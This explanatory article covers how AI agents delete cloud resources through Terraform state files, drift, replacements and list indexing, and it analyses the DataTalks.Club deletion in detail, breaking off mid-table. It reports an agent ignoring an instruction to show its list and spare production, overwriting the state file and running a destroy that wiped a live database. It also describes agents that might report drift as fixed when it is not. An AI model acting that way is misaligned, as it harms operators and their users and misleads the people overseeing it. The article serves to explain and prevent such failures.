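# How AI agents delete cloud infrastructure through Terraform, Kubernetes and cloud commands

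## How infrastructure commands work and how agents come to run them

AI agents now run commands that create, change and delete cloud infrastructure, meaning the servers, networks, databases and disks that companies rent from providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It runs a command, reads the result and repeats this until the model returns a final answer. In several reported cases, an agent deleted part of a production environment, the live systems users depend on, during a cleanup or repair. The best-known cases concern DataTalks.Club, an online teaching community for data engineers; Cost Explorer, the AWS service that shows customers their spending; PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses; and Replit, a platform for writing software with AI. Some of these accounts are disputed. Understanding them requires knowing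 what the commands do and which ones show their effects in advance.

### Infrastructure as code

An operator can create a server by clicking through a provider's website, but this becomes unmanageable with fifty servers because nobody remembers who chose which settings. Infrastructure as code means describing servers, networks and databases in text files that a tool turns into real cloud resources. HashiCorp's Terraform is a widely used tool for this. OpenTofu is its open-source fork, a copy that other developers maintain separately. Spacelift, a vendor of infrastructure software, notes that OpenTofu's plan command is based on the same idea as Terraform's.

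Suppose a small online shop needs a private network, a web server and a database of orders. The text files that say which resources should exist are the configuration. Heavily shortened, the shop's configuration looks like this:

```
resource "aws_vpc" "shop" {          # the network
  cidr_block = "10.0.0.0/16"
}
resource "aws_instance" "web" {      # the server
  instance_type = "t3.small"
}
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" { # the database
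  engine = "postgres"
}
```

Each block declares one resource. According to HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?*, such files are declarative, meaning that they describe the end state and Terraform works out the steps. It determines the order from the dependencies between resources, so the operator doesn't write an instruction to create a network before the server that goes in it.

Terraform keeps a state file to record which real resources it manages, because the configuration does not identify them. When Terraform creates the web server, AWS assigns it an identifier such as `i-abcd1234`, and Terraform records in the state file that `aws_instance.web` refers to that machine. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes used tags on the resources instead, but not every resource or provider supports tags. By default, Terraform saves the state file in the directory where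 the operator ran the command, which may be on one person's laptop. HashiCorp recommends that teams keep it in shared remote storage so that everyone works from the same record. The DataTalks.Club deletion began with a missing or outdated state file.

The configuration, the state file and the real cloud resources should match, but often they don't. If a colleague enlarges the web server by hand on the AWS website, the real server no longer matches the files. Any such difference between the real resources and the configuration or state file is called drift.

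### Plan, apply and destroy

The command `terraform plan` previews changes without making them. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that, by default, Terraform reads the current condition of the resources it manages, compares the configuration with its record and proposes the actions that would make the cloud match the configuration. On the shop's first run, the plan lists three creations. If the operator later asks for a bigger server, it lists one change. If somebody removes the database block from the configuration, it lists one deletion, because the state file still contains the database.

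That last case is an ordinary way to delete a resource. HashiCorp's *Destroy a resource* gives removing the block and then applying as the first method. So an edit that removes three lines will delete a database at the next apply, even if the word "delete" appears nowhere in the files.

Some settings can't be changed on an existing resource. To change one of these, Terraform plans a replacement, in which it deletes the resource and creates a new one with the new setting. Replacing the shop's web server may cause a few minutes of downtime, but a replacement database starts without the old one's orders.

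By default, `terraform apply` makes a new plan, shows it and waits for the operator's approval before carrying out the changes. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* describes two ways to bypass the approval prompt. The option `-auto-approve` skips it, for deletions as well as for harmless changes. The operator can also save a plan to a file and pass that file to apply, which Terraform treats as approval. HashiCorp intends saved plans mainly for automation, and recommends that anyone who uses `-auto-approve` in automation review a plan first. A third option, `-input=false`, disables all prompts without approving the plan, so the operation fails.

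`terraform destroy` deletes everything recorded in the state file. It is shorthand for `terraform apply -destroy`, and `terraform plan -destroy` previews what it would remove. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* presents it as a convenience for temporary development environments and adds that operators will typically not want to destroy long-lived production objects. The command does not affect resources outside the current Terraform project, according to another HashiCorp tutorial. The same command would delete the shop's three resources or the three hundred listed in another company's state file.

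### Kubernetes and direct cloud commands

Kubernetes is a system that keeps a declared set of containers running. A container is a package that holds a program and everything it needs. For example, an operator might declare that three copies of the shop's web program should run. The Kubernetes documentation calls such a declaration a "record of intent". Kubernetes' *Resources + Controllers Overview* explains that background programs called controllers watch for differences between these records and the cluster (the group of machines that runs the containers), then change the cluster to match. If one copy crashes, a controller starts another. Deleting the declaration also deletes the copies. Operators usually send these instructions with the command-line program `kubectl`.

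Cloud providers also offer their own command-line tools. The AWS command `aws ec2 terminate-instances --instance-ids i-abcd1234` sends one request, and AWS starts deleting that server. The tool doesn't read a configuration or state file, and it doesn't list the consequences beforehand. A program can also send this kind of request directly to a provider's API, the interface software uses to give the provider instructions. The PocketOS deletion came from a direct API request.

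By default, Terraform shows a plan and asks for approval before making changes, though the operator can turn the prompt off. A direct command acts at once unless the operator asks for a preview, and not every tool has one. Kubernetes has several optional checks. A server-side dry run returns the object as Kubernetes would have stored it, and `kubectl diff` shows how that differs from the live object. *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) introduced both. For deletions, *KEP-3895*, a design proposal, adds an `-i` flag to `kubectl delete` that lists the affected resources and waits for a yes or no.

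### Why deletion differs from other errors

Most configuration mistakes are easy to reverse. If the operator gives the shop's server too little memory, they can correct the number and apply again. They can usually recover even a deleted server this way, because `terraform destroy` leaves the configuration untouched and the next apply creates what HashiCorp calls "new instances of the destroyed infrastructure". The shop's site is down for customers until the new server is running.

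Apply also recreates the database with the right name, engine and size, but without any orders, because the configuration never included the data. Unlike the network and web server in the example, a stateful resource such as a database or disk has contents that nobody can rebuild from the configuration. After the rebuild, `terraform plan` may well report that no changes are needed, since the new database matches its description. An operator or agent relying on this check would conclude that the repair had worked.

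Recovering the orders then depends on a backup that survived. Cloud teams use the term blast radius for how much a wrong command can affect, and for a deletion this can include the backups. There may also be little time to intervene, because Terraform runs up to ten operations at once by default. Many tools and providers therefore offer deletion protection, a setting that blocks deletion of a resource until someone turns the setting off.

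### The agent's loop

A language model produces text and can't access a server by itself. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the model proposes a shell command, a file edit or an API call, and a program called the harness runs it and returns the result as text. The cycle repeats until the turn ends.

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to remove an old test server. The agent first runs a command that lists the servers. It reads the names and identifiers in the output, proposes a command that terminates one of the servers, and then lists them again to check. The harness receives the listing and termination commands in the same form, as text to run in a shell. The distinction between a harmless listing and an irreversible deletion has to come from the model, a rule in the harness, the permissions on the cloud account or a person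 who reads the command before it runs.

How much a person reads depends on the approval mode. Ji and colleagues describe a range of modes, in which the harness requires approval for every action, approves low-risk edits automatically, or lets the agent work with full autonomy, sometimes inside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment that limits what its commands can reach). Terraform has its own confirmation prompt, which the agent can skip by adding `-auto-approve` to an apply. The harness's prompt is then the only one left, and full autonomy removes that one too.

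Even when the harness asks for permission, users nearly always grant it. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts, according to a figure from its maker, Anthropic, cited by Ji and colleagues. Most of those requests were presumably fine, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness, but it does mean that prompts rarely stop anything. Anthropic gave approval fatigue as a reason for building a mode with fewer prompts.

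Some developers turn off the prompts altogether. *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), by the security company UpGuard, reports on more than 18,000 agent configuration files from public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. One in five developers had let agents perform high-risk actions without human oversight. UpGuard sells risk-management products, and public files may not resemble the ones companies keep private. The finding also covers access to developers' own computers, not cloud accounts, though the two are hard to separate.

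### Whose credentials the agent uses

An agent's cloud access is hard to keep separate from its operator's because the operator's login is usually already on the computer. An operator who works with AWS or Kubernetes has signed in, and the command-line tools use the stored credentials automatically. An agent started in the same terminal therefore has the same access. Reusing that login takes no extra work, while giving the agent less access requires someone to create a separate role (a set of cloud permissions that a person or program takes on when it acts) and decide what that role may do.

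Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks in which 53% of engineers log agent actions under their own identities or personal access tokens. The provider then receives a valid request under an authorised employee's identity and has no reason to refuse it. People who look after infrastructure tend to have broad permissions because their job includes deleting things, and the agent gets those permissions whether or not its task needs them. Sharing an identity also makes it harder to trace the agent's actions afterwards, and 40% of the organisations had at some point been unable to reconstruct what an agent did.

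### How common such access is

In October 2026 Help Net Security's *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development* reported a LocalStack survey in which 79% of respondents said their teams give AI agents cloud access for development, testing or staging (a copy of the production environment used for testing). They did so despite worries about leaked credentials, misconfigurations, rising costs and production failures. LocalStack has a commercial interest in the results because it sells simulated cloud environments that run locally, which it markets as a way for agents to test software without access to live cloud infrastructure (LocalStack, 2026).

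The 79% does not cover production. A larger Palo Alto Networks survey of 2,800 cloud security executives and practitioners in ten countries comes closer. It found that nearly three-quarters of organisations let agents modify code, the configuration of their delivery pipelines (the automated steps that test and release software) or production environments. DQ Channels' *Palo Alto Networks report highlights sensitive data exposure as top AI risk* gives 89% from the same report for agents that can create or modify code, infrastructure or delivery workflows. Neither figure shows how many agents could delete a live database, because both count an agent that may only edit source code the same as one with an administrator's login. Restricting an agent to staging doesn't reliably limit the damage either, since the PocketOS agent was reportedly working on a staging task.

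## How a missing or outdated state file leads to the wrong deletions

The state file determines what `terraform destroy` deletes. If someone replaces that file, the same command run in the same directory with the same login deletes different resources. An agent deleted the DataTalks.Club course platform this way in February 2026, when it was supposed to be removing duplicates.

### What Terraform compares

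Let C be the resources that the configuration describes, S the resources that the state file records, and R the resources that really exist in the cloud account. In these terms, HashiCorp's *Resource Behavior* gives the following rules for an apply:

- If a resource is in C but not in S, Terraform creates it.
- If a resource is in S but not in C, Terraform deletes it.
- If a resource is in both but its settings have changed, Terraform updates or replaces it.

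The rule for `terraform destroy` is shorter: it deletes everything in S.

According to HashiCorp's *State*, Terraform refreshes its record from the real infrastructure before any operation, but the refresh covers only the resources already in the state file. It detects when a colleague has deleted a recorded server by hand, but not when they have created a new one. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes resources made outside Terraform as invisible to it. This is partly because cloud providers have no central record of the whole infrastructure's condition, so a program has to know that a particular server exists before it can request information about it.

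Querying the provider is also slow. Each request takes hundreds of milliseconds, according to HashiCorp, and providers limit how many requests a customer can make in a given period. Operators of large infrastructures therefore often turn off even the refresh, and Terraform then treats the values in the state file as the truth. A separate command searches for unrecorded resources so that the operator can bring them under Terraform's management, but according to HashiCorp's *terraform query command*, it returns only what the operator specifies in a query file. An ordinary plan doesn't run this search.

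Terraform therefore treats a resource that is in R and C but missing from S as not yet built, and the plan proposes a second copy. A HashiCorp support article describes a case in which a run failed partway through a replacement and never uploaded its final state file, so the new resource existed in the cloud but was missing from S. The fix was to import the resource, which adds it to S without creating anything. The next plan showed no changes.

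An outdated state file can also make an ordinary apply delete something. Suppose the small shop from the previous section hands its orders database to another team. The operator removes the database from the configuration and the state file but leaves the real database running. HashiCorp's *Manage resources in Terraform state* mentions that this kind of adjustment is occasionally needed. Six months later, somebody restores an old copy of the state file. The database is then in the state file but not in the configuration, so Terraform correctly follows its rules and lists the database for deletion in the next plan.

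These rules don't depend on how much a resource matters. Unless someone has turned on deletion protection, Terraform treats a database with years of customer records the same as an empty test database created this morning. Each is one entry in S, and each adds one to the number of deletions in the plan.

### An example with 40 resources and 12 duplicates

A hypothetical company runs its production environment on 40 resources. The configuration describes all 40, and the state file on the operator's old laptop records them. The operator buys a new laptop and copies the configuration to it, but forgets the state file.

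On the new laptop, S is empty, so Terraform plans to create all 40 resources. It can't tell that they already exist, and AWS generally allows the duplicates because a customer may want two similar servers. The operator notices the long list and interrupts the apply after Terraform has created 12 duplicates. The account now contains 52 resources, and the new state file lists only the 12 duplicates.

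What happens next depends on the file in the working directory:

| State file in use | Resources in the account | `terraform apply` would | `terraform destroy` would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, before the interrupted apply | 40 | create 40 duplicates | delete nothing |
| New file, listing the 12 duplicates | 52 | create 28 more duplicates | delete the 12 duplicates |
| Old file, listing the 40 production resources | 52 | change nothing | delete the 40 production resources and leave the 12 duplicates |

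Running `terraform destroy` with the new state file removes the duplicates, as the operator wants, but running it after the old file is restored deletes production and leaves the duplicates running.

An ordinary `terraform plan` just beforehand wouldn't have revealed this, because once the old file is back, C and S agree and the plan reports no changes. The operator does need the old file eventually, since it is the correct record of production, but it is safe to restore it only after destroying the duplicates with the new file. If the old file overwrites the new one before then, it also erases Terraform's only record of the 12 duplicates, and someone has to find them by hand.

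Reading the names in a deletion plan doesn't help much either, because the same configuration produced both sets of resources and both state files use the same names. In the old file `aws_instance.web` refers to the production server, and in the new file to the duplicate. Only the identifiers that AWS assigned, such as `i-abcd1234`, distinguish them. The same problem affects the `-target` option, which HashiCorp documents as a way to limit a destroy to a particular resource and its dependencies. With the old file in place, `terraform destroy -target aws_instance.web` still deletes production resources, though fewer of them.

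### The DataTalks.Club deletion of 26 February 2026

Alexey Grigorev, who founded DataTalks.Club, described the deletion in his post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He later gave a less detailed account in an interview with Rootly, an incident-management company, which published it as *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Grigorev teaches Terraform, and he told Rootly that he knew this project well enough to change it if somebody woke him at night.

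Grigorev was using the coding agent Claude Code to move the website of another project, AI Shipping Labs, from GitHub's free hosting to AWS. DataTalks.Club already had a private network on AWS and a bastion host, a guarded machine through which administrators reach that network, and he wanted the new site to share them. The agent advised him to keep the new project separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. As a result, changes to the new site went through the same Terraform project as a live course platform with two and a half years of student work. That project kept the platform's development and production environments in a single state file.

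Grigorev started deploying at about 10 PM. The first sign of a problem came when the agent ran `terraform plan`, which listed about a hundred resources to create where he expected five or six. If both figures are roughly right, about 95 of those resources already existed. Grigorev noticed, but he was running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts, so the apply began before he had taken in the number.

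He stopped it and asked why Terraform was creating so many resources. The agent answered, correctly, that Terraform had no record of any existing ones. He had recently changed computers and thought the state file was in shared storage, but it was on the old machine. By this point the output had shown both the symptom and its cause, and no production resource had been deleted. The damage so far was some unwanted duplicates.

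Grigorev then told the agent to use the AWS command-line tool to distinguish the new resources from the production ones, and to delete only the new ones. In the Rootly interview, he adds that he explicitly told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them. Meanwhile, he went to the old computer, archived the Terraform folder, including the state file, and copied the archive over. Thinking the cleanup had finished, he pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the new resources with the recorded ones.

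Before the cleanup had finished, the agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the current state file with the one for the course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. The overwrite was the second sign of trouble, and it was much easier to miss than a hundred unexpected resources.

The third came when the agent wrote that it could not complete the deletion the way it had been and would run `terraform destroy` instead. It said that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler than through AWS CLI". Until then the agent had been identifying resources and deleting them one at a time. The new command would delete everything listed in the state file. Grigorev read the message and found it logical. In the post-mortem he says he didn't stop the agent, while in the interview he remembers agreeing with some enthusiasm because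 deleting things one by one seemed pointless.

Terraform would normally give one more warning. In the sample output in HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure*, it lists each resource with its identifier and settings, gives the total to destroy, warns that there is no undo and accepts only "yes" as confirmation. Grigorev's timeline attributes the deletion to an "auto-approve command", which suggests that nobody had to type "yes". Terraform would still have printed the list, but he doesn't mention reading it in either account.

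The destroy command finished at about 11 PM. Grigorev thought it had removed only duplicates until he found that the course platform was down. In the AWS console, he saw that the database was gone, along with the private network, the container cluster, the load balancers that distribute incoming traffic, and the bastion host. When he asked the agent where the database was, the agent replied that it had deleted it.

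### The recovery

Grigorev told Rootly that he wasn't worried at first, because AWS took a snapshot, a full copy of the database, at 2 AM every night. But when he opened the list of snapshots, it was empty. The event log showed that AWS had made one that morning, but nothing opened when he clicked on the entry. Deleting the database had also deleted the snapshots, which he hadn't known could happen.

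Around midnight he upgraded to a more expensive AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill and promised an answer within an hour for production failures. Support replied in about 40 minutes. They confirmed that the deletion request had covered the snapshots as well as the database, but found a snapshot on their side that he couldn't see. During a call of 40 to 60 minutes, a support engineer tried to restore it, then passed the case to an internal team.

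While he waited, Grigorev rebuilt the rest of the infrastructure fairly quickly with Terraform, merging several load balancers into one. He could only create an empty database, ready to receive the data if AWS recovered it. He was already planning how to rescue the course that was then running, but he writes that the loss would have been permanent for the older courses.

AWS restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion, and it appeared in Grigorev's console. He recreated the database from it, and the platform was back online by about 10 PM on 27 February. One table of student answers, `courses_answer`, contained 1,943,200 rows. If AWS had restored that morning's 2 AM snapshot, the table would have been missing up to 21 hours of new submissions, though Grigorev reports that all homework assignments were visible. He then had to delete the temporary empty database without confusing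 it with the real one.

He has since moved the state file to shared storage, and he told his readers that agents no longer run his Terraform commands.

### Whether Terraform should remove what Terraform created

The agent's argument for `terraform destroy` is often sound. Terraform records the dependencies between resources in the state file and uses them to delete the resources in the right order. This helps when a cleanup by individual commands gets stuck, as this one had.

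`terraform destroy` deletes the resources listed in the state file, so it works as intended only if that list matches what the operator wants to delete. The command deletes any resource that is listed by mistake and leaves behind any duplicate that is missing from the list. After the agent unpacked the archive, the state file listed the production platform, but the operator wanted to delete only the remaining duplicates. The command therefore deleted the platform and left duplicates behind.

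The agent's reason was that Terraform had created the duplicates, but this doesn't establish that S equals D. Terraform had also created the production database and everything else in the account that mattered, so the agent couldn't use that reason to distinguish the resources to delete from the resources to keep.

The same argument might have been right half an hour earlier. Before the swap, the state file on the new laptop should have listed only the resources from the interrupted apply. Running `terraform destroy` then would probably have been safer than Grigorev's method, which required the agent to work out from the AWS listings which of two similar resources was live. This makes the mistake hard to catch by judging the command alone. An experienced operator could approve the proposal before the swap but should refuse it afterward, because of a change in a file that the proposal didn't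 mention.

Grigorev told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file into the working folder and then run destroy, because he knows what that does. This is plausible, though he is judging his own hypothetical behaviour. Splitting the job between a person and an agent did make a difference here, because Grigorev knew what was in the archive but didn't know the agent had unpacked it. Neither account mentions the agent checking which resources the state file now listed.

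The check would have been short, because the preview from `terraform plan -destroy` includes the identifiers and the agent had already listed the duplicates during the cleanup. Any identifier in the plan but not on that list was a reason to stop, and the production database's identifier would have been one of them.

Terraform has its own protection against mixed-up state files, but it applies to a different operation, uploading one state file over another. Each state file contains a lineage, which is an identifier Terraform assigns when it first creates the state, and a serial number that increases as the state changes. According to HashiCorp's *terraform state push command*, the command blocks the upload if the two lineages differ or if the file being replaced has the higher serial number. The operator can override both checks with `-force`. In coolbreeze's forum thread *Importance of 'lineage'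 in Terraform state file*, the user apparentlymart explains that in early versions the lineage check caught people who were about to overwrite the production state with the staging state.

Grigorev's two files would presumably have failed this check, because Terraform had started a fresh state on the new laptop, and that file should have had a different lineage from the one in the archive. But unpacking an archive doesn't go through `terraform state push`, so nothing compared the two files.

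### Where press reports differ from Grigorev's account

The story spread widely, and several versions of it suggest the wrong cause. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the deletion to an error in setting up a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell production from the duplicates. This covers the missing state file but omits the restored one. The Swiss IT Magazine's *Claude Code vernichtet produktive Daten aus zweieinhalb Jahren* also omits the restored file, and it wrongly says that Grigorev moved to a new server, when he had only changed computers. The missing state file explains the duplicates but not the deletion, because a destroy run with the new laptop's own state file would have had no production resources to delete.

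The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* includes the restored state file and calls it outdated. The file was older than the one it replaced, but it was a better record of production, which is why the command found everything.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that the agent followed the newly arrived state file and ran `destroy` so that it could set everything up correctly afterwards. Grigorev instead describes a cleanup that had got stuck, with no plan to rebuild. The article also reports that the command wiped both websites, whereas he lists only the infrastructure behind the course platform.

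Accounts disagree most sharply about who asked for the deletion. Varunram Ganesh, the founder of the company Lapis, mocked Grigorev on social media for telling Claude to destroy his infrastructure and then complaining when it did. Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder's production database, Indian-origin peer slams 'childish' prompt* repeated the remark, and Financial Express' *'Prompt like a 6-year-old'* reported in its own words that Grigorev's instructions had led to the destroy command. Grigorev had asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. In both of his accounts, the agent proposed the destroy command and he let it go ahead.

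That doesn't clear him, and he calls the incident his own fault. He told Rootly that Claude wasn't to blame. But both detailed accounts are his, and they differ in some details, including how the agent worded its proposal. Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when Nolan's article appeared.

The outcome has also been misreported. *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor that is labelled as AI-generated, states that Grigorev lost 2.5 years of data, but he lost access to it for about a day. Anyone counting such incidents from the monitor's summaries would record this one as a permanent loss.

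## How drift makes a plan delete live resources

Terraform can plan to delete a live database even when the state file is complete and belongs to the right environment. One cause is drift, which occurs when someone changes the real database but not the configuration that describes it. Another is an edit to the configuration that affects more resources than its author intended.

### From a manual change to a planned reversal

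HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* gives a small example. Terraform creates a server with a security group (a set of firewall rules) that allows remote logins on port 22. Someone then uses the AWS command-line tool to create a second group, which opens port 8080 for web traffic, and attaches it to the server in place of the first.

During the next plan, Terraform's refresh picks up the new group, but only in memory. The state file doesn't change until an apply completes, according to HashiCorp's *Run a refresh-only operation*. The configuration still has the old group, so Terraform plans to restore it. Applying that plan would close port 8080 and cut off the web traffic.

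To keep the manual change, the operator has to write it into the configuration. Terraform has a `-refresh-only` option, which shows the drift without proposing to undo it. Applying a refresh-only plan updates the state file but not the configuration, so the next ordinary plan still proposes to reverse the change. An agent that stops after the refresh-only apply could wrongly report the drift as fixed.

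Many manual changes are deliberate. In interviews with a major cloud provider, Yang and colleagues learned that engineers bypassed Terraform to fix an outage immediately, try out performance settings, or turn on extra logging while debugging. If nobody copies the outage fix into the configuration, the next apply may bring the outage back.

### When Terraform can't change a setting back

Terraform can restore a firewall rule by updating the server. But if a database setting has drifted and Terraform can only change it by replacing the database, reversing the drift also deletes the data.

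Terraform replaces an existing AWS database when its storage encryption setting changes. In a HashiCorp forum thread, *Terraform attempts to destroy existing aws_db_instance when trying to add storage_encrypted*, a user added `storage_encrypted = true` to an existing database and found that the plan would destroy it. Another user pointed to the source code of Terraform's AWS provider, the plug-in that turns Terraform's instructions into AWS requests. The code marks this setting `ForceNew`, which means any change to it requires a replacement. A `prevent_destroy` setting in the user's configuration stopped the plan with an error.

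Drift can trigger the same replacement in the other direction. Suppose the small shop's orders database is unencrypted. Before an audit, a colleague makes an encrypted copy by hand, switches the shop to it and imports it into the state file in place of the original. She forgets the configuration, which still has `storage_encrypted = false`. A week later, someone asks an agent for a bigger web server. Shortened, the plan reads:

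```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = true -> false # forces replacement
    }

  # aws_instance.web will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_instance" "web" {
      ~ instance_type = "t3.small" -> "t3.large"
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The agent's edit to the server is correct, but applying the plan would also delete the orders and create an empty, unencrypted database. Omitting the encryption line from the configuration should have the same effect, because the default is `false`, according to *DB Instance Storage Not Encrypted*, a rule in the KICS security scanner for infrastructure code.

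A mismatch like this can arise without a manual change. In *I'm creating a RDS mysql instance from a snapshot*, a user of Pulumi, another infrastructure-as-code tool, describes restoring a database from an unencrypted snapshot with encryption turned on in the code. The new database was unencrypted, but no error or warning appeared. Pulumi then tried to replace the database on every run.

### How to read a plan

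Terraform marks each planned action with a symbol and a phrase:

| Symbol | Phrase in the plan | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `+` | will be created | creates a new resource |
| `~` | will be updated in-place | changes settings and keeps the resource |
| `-` | will be destroyed | deletes the resource |
| `-/+` | must be replaced | deletes the old resource, then creates a new one |
| `+/-` | must be replaced | creates the new resource first, then deletes the old one |

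Creating the new resource first can shorten a server's downtime, but it doesn't save a database's contents.

The plan also shows why Terraform would replace or delete a resource. The comment `# forces replacement` appears beside the setting responsible, which in the shop's plan is encryption. For a deletion, Terraform usually prints the reason under the resource's name, for example that the resource is no longer in the configuration.

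The summary line at the end of the plan doesn't count replacements separately. Each one adds 1 to the creations and 1 to the deletions, so the shop's "1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy" could also describe a new test server, a resized web server and the removal of an unused disk. Comparing the summary with the request can still reveal a problem. If someone asked only for a bigger server, nothing should be destroyed, so a 1 before "to destroy" is a reason to read the rest of the plan.

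### Renaming a resource without recording the move

Terraform tracks each resource by an address made of its type and its label in the configuration, such as `aws_db_instance.orders`. An agent tidying the files might change the label to `shop_orders`. The database itself hasn't changed, but the state file still lists it under the old address, while the configuration now has only the new one. Terraform therefore plans to delete the existing database and create a new one.

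HashiCorp's *Unexpected re-creation of resources when modifying variable with for_each* shows the same thing happening to a resource in a group that Terraform tracks by name. After someone changes the name, the plan contains one creation and one deletion, with the old name's absence from the group listed as the reason.

To prevent this, the operator records the move in the configuration:

```
moved {
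  from = aws_db_instance.orders
  to   = aws_db_instance.shop_orders
}
```

Terraform then changes the address in its record and leaves the database alone.

A `moved` block doesn't help when the edit changes the resource's real name in the cloud. The British Ministry of Justice's *AWS resource naming issue* describes resources on its platform whose names included their owning team's name. AWS couldn't rename them in place, so if a team changed its name, Terraform would try to destroy and recreate them. The ministry warned that this would almost certainly cause downtime if nobody noticed it in the plan. Its developers configured Terraform to ignore changes to the resource names, so that a team could change its name without losing its resources.

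### Removing one of three numbered tables

A one-word edit to a list can delete resources that the request never mentioned. Suppose a configuration creates three tables in DynamoDB, an AWS database service:

```
variable "tables" {
  default = ["a", "b", "c"]
}
resource "aws_dynamodb_table" "t" {
  count = length(var.tables)
  name  = var.tables[count.index]
  # other required settings omitted
}
```

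The `count` line creates one table for each item in the list. Terraform identifies the tables by number, starting from 0, as HashiCorp's *count reference* explains. A user asks an agent to remove table a, and the agent deletes `"a"` from the list. Table b is now the first item and table c the second, but the state file still has them under their old numbers:

| Address | Real table | Name after the edit | Planned action |
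|---|---|---|---|
| `t[0]` | a | b | replace |
| `t[1]` | b | c | replace |
| `t[2]` | c | none | delete |

DynamoDB can't rename a table, so each changed name forces a replacement. The user asked to remove one table, but the summary line reads "Plan: 2 to add, 0 to change, 3 to destroy". If the apply finishes, the account contains tables called b and c, as the user wanted, but both are empty. The apply can also fail partway through if Terraform tries to create the new b while the old one still exists.

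AWS gives a similar warning about CloudFormation, its own infrastructure-as-code tool. In its example, replacing a DynamoDB table loses the data and the connections that pass the table's changes to other programs.

The damage depends on the item's position in the list. Removing b would produce a plan with 1 resource to add and 2 to destroy. Removing c, the last item, would delete only c, so an agent that had once removed the last item safely would have no warning that removing the first would destroy other resources too.

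A HashiCorp support article confirms how the numbering shifts. In its example, removing the third of five items produces a plan that destroys the resource for the last item and updates two others, including the one for the removed item. Those two survive because the test resources accept a new value in place.

The article recommends `for_each`, which tracks resources by name instead of number. Removing table `a` would then produce a plan with 0 to add, 0 to change and 1 to destroy. But switching existing tables from `count` to `for_each` changes all of their addresses. If the agent makes the switch and removes `a` in the same edit, without recording the moves, the plan again shows 2 to add, 0 to change and 3 to destroy. A forum answer in *How to remove the resource from specific index of count* avoids this with one `moved` block for each existing numbered resource, so that Terraform deletes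 only the unwanted one.

HashiCorp's documentation has become less explicit about the problem. An older page, *The count Meta-Argument*, calls numbering resources from a list "fragile" and explains what happens when someone removes an item from the middle. The current reference still recommends `for_each` when resources need distinct values, but it drops that warning and uses `count` to create one server per subnet in a list as an example. An agent that copied this example would reproduce the problem.

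### What a shortened plan leaves out

A plan for hundreds of resources can run to thousands of lines. An agent may filter it with a search command or read only the end, and the harness may truncate it. In the three-table example, a search for "will be destroyed" finds one line, because Terraform describes the two replacements as "must be replaced". The user asked for one deletion, so the filtered output looks right, although the line refers to table c.

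Reading only the summary line has the opposite weakness. It shows three deletions but not which tables they affect or why.

Yang and colleagues tested how agents cope with long plans. They built NSync, which updates the configuration to match changes made outside Terraform. It reads the cloud provider's log of requests, uses a language model to work out which changes persisted, and edits the files. Its `drift_report` tool replaces the full plan with a list of the drifted resources and their locations in the code.

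The researchers deployed five public Terraform projects on AWS, each with 47 to 1,930 resources. They created 372 cases of drift by applying altered configurations from a separate folder. They compared NSync with a general-purpose agent with a shell and file-editing tools. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. An attempt passed if a plan comparing the edited configuration with the correct state listed nothing except imports.

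| | General-purpose agent | NSync |
|---|---|---|
| Average success of a single attempt | 49% | 80% |
| At least one of three attempts correct | 71% | 97% |

The single-attempt figures are closer to what an operator would experience, because an operator has no answer key to show which of three attempts is correct.

The general-purpose agent relied heavily on raw plans, which filled the model's context window. An automatic summary then discarded useful details. The agent sometimes concluded that it should apply the old configuration, which would have reversed the changes it was supposed to record. On a project with 193 resources, removing `drift_report` cut NSync's success rate over three attempts from 98% to 60%, close to the general-purpose agent's 57%. This suggests that shortening a plan can help an agent considerably if the shortened version still lists the resources that changed, as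 `drift_report` does.

The study didn't measure unintended deletions separately. A patch that would have deleted a database counted as one failure, and so did a patch with a wrong tag. The researchers judged patches by their plans and didn't apply them. Their scoring also inserted `moved` blocks when an agent described the right resource under a different name. This is fair for newly discovered resources, which had no label in the original configuration, but it means the scores don't measure how often agents forget to record a move.

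NSync also assumes that the operator wants to keep every change. If someone accidentally deleted a database, NSync would remove it from the configuration too, and later plans would no longer show it as missing. The researchers leave the problem of telling wanted drift from unwanted drift to future work.

### When a tool returns nothing

An agent investigating drift also depends on correct output from its tools. If a command times out and returns an empty result, the agent may conclude that a running resource is missing.

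*RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) tests a system designed for this problem. One agent chooses what to check and interprets the results, while another writes and runs the commands. The first agent may draw a conclusion only after a set number of different commands have tested the same property. For example, it might need both a ping and a test message before deciding whether a machine is reachable.

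The researchers used AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark that runs small cloud applications and introduces faults into them. They imitated a broken tool by making either the log tool or the metrics tool return empty text without an error. They ran each task five times with the model gpt-oss-120b and compared RIVA with a single agent.

| System | Working tools | Empty logs | Empty metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
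| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one check | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
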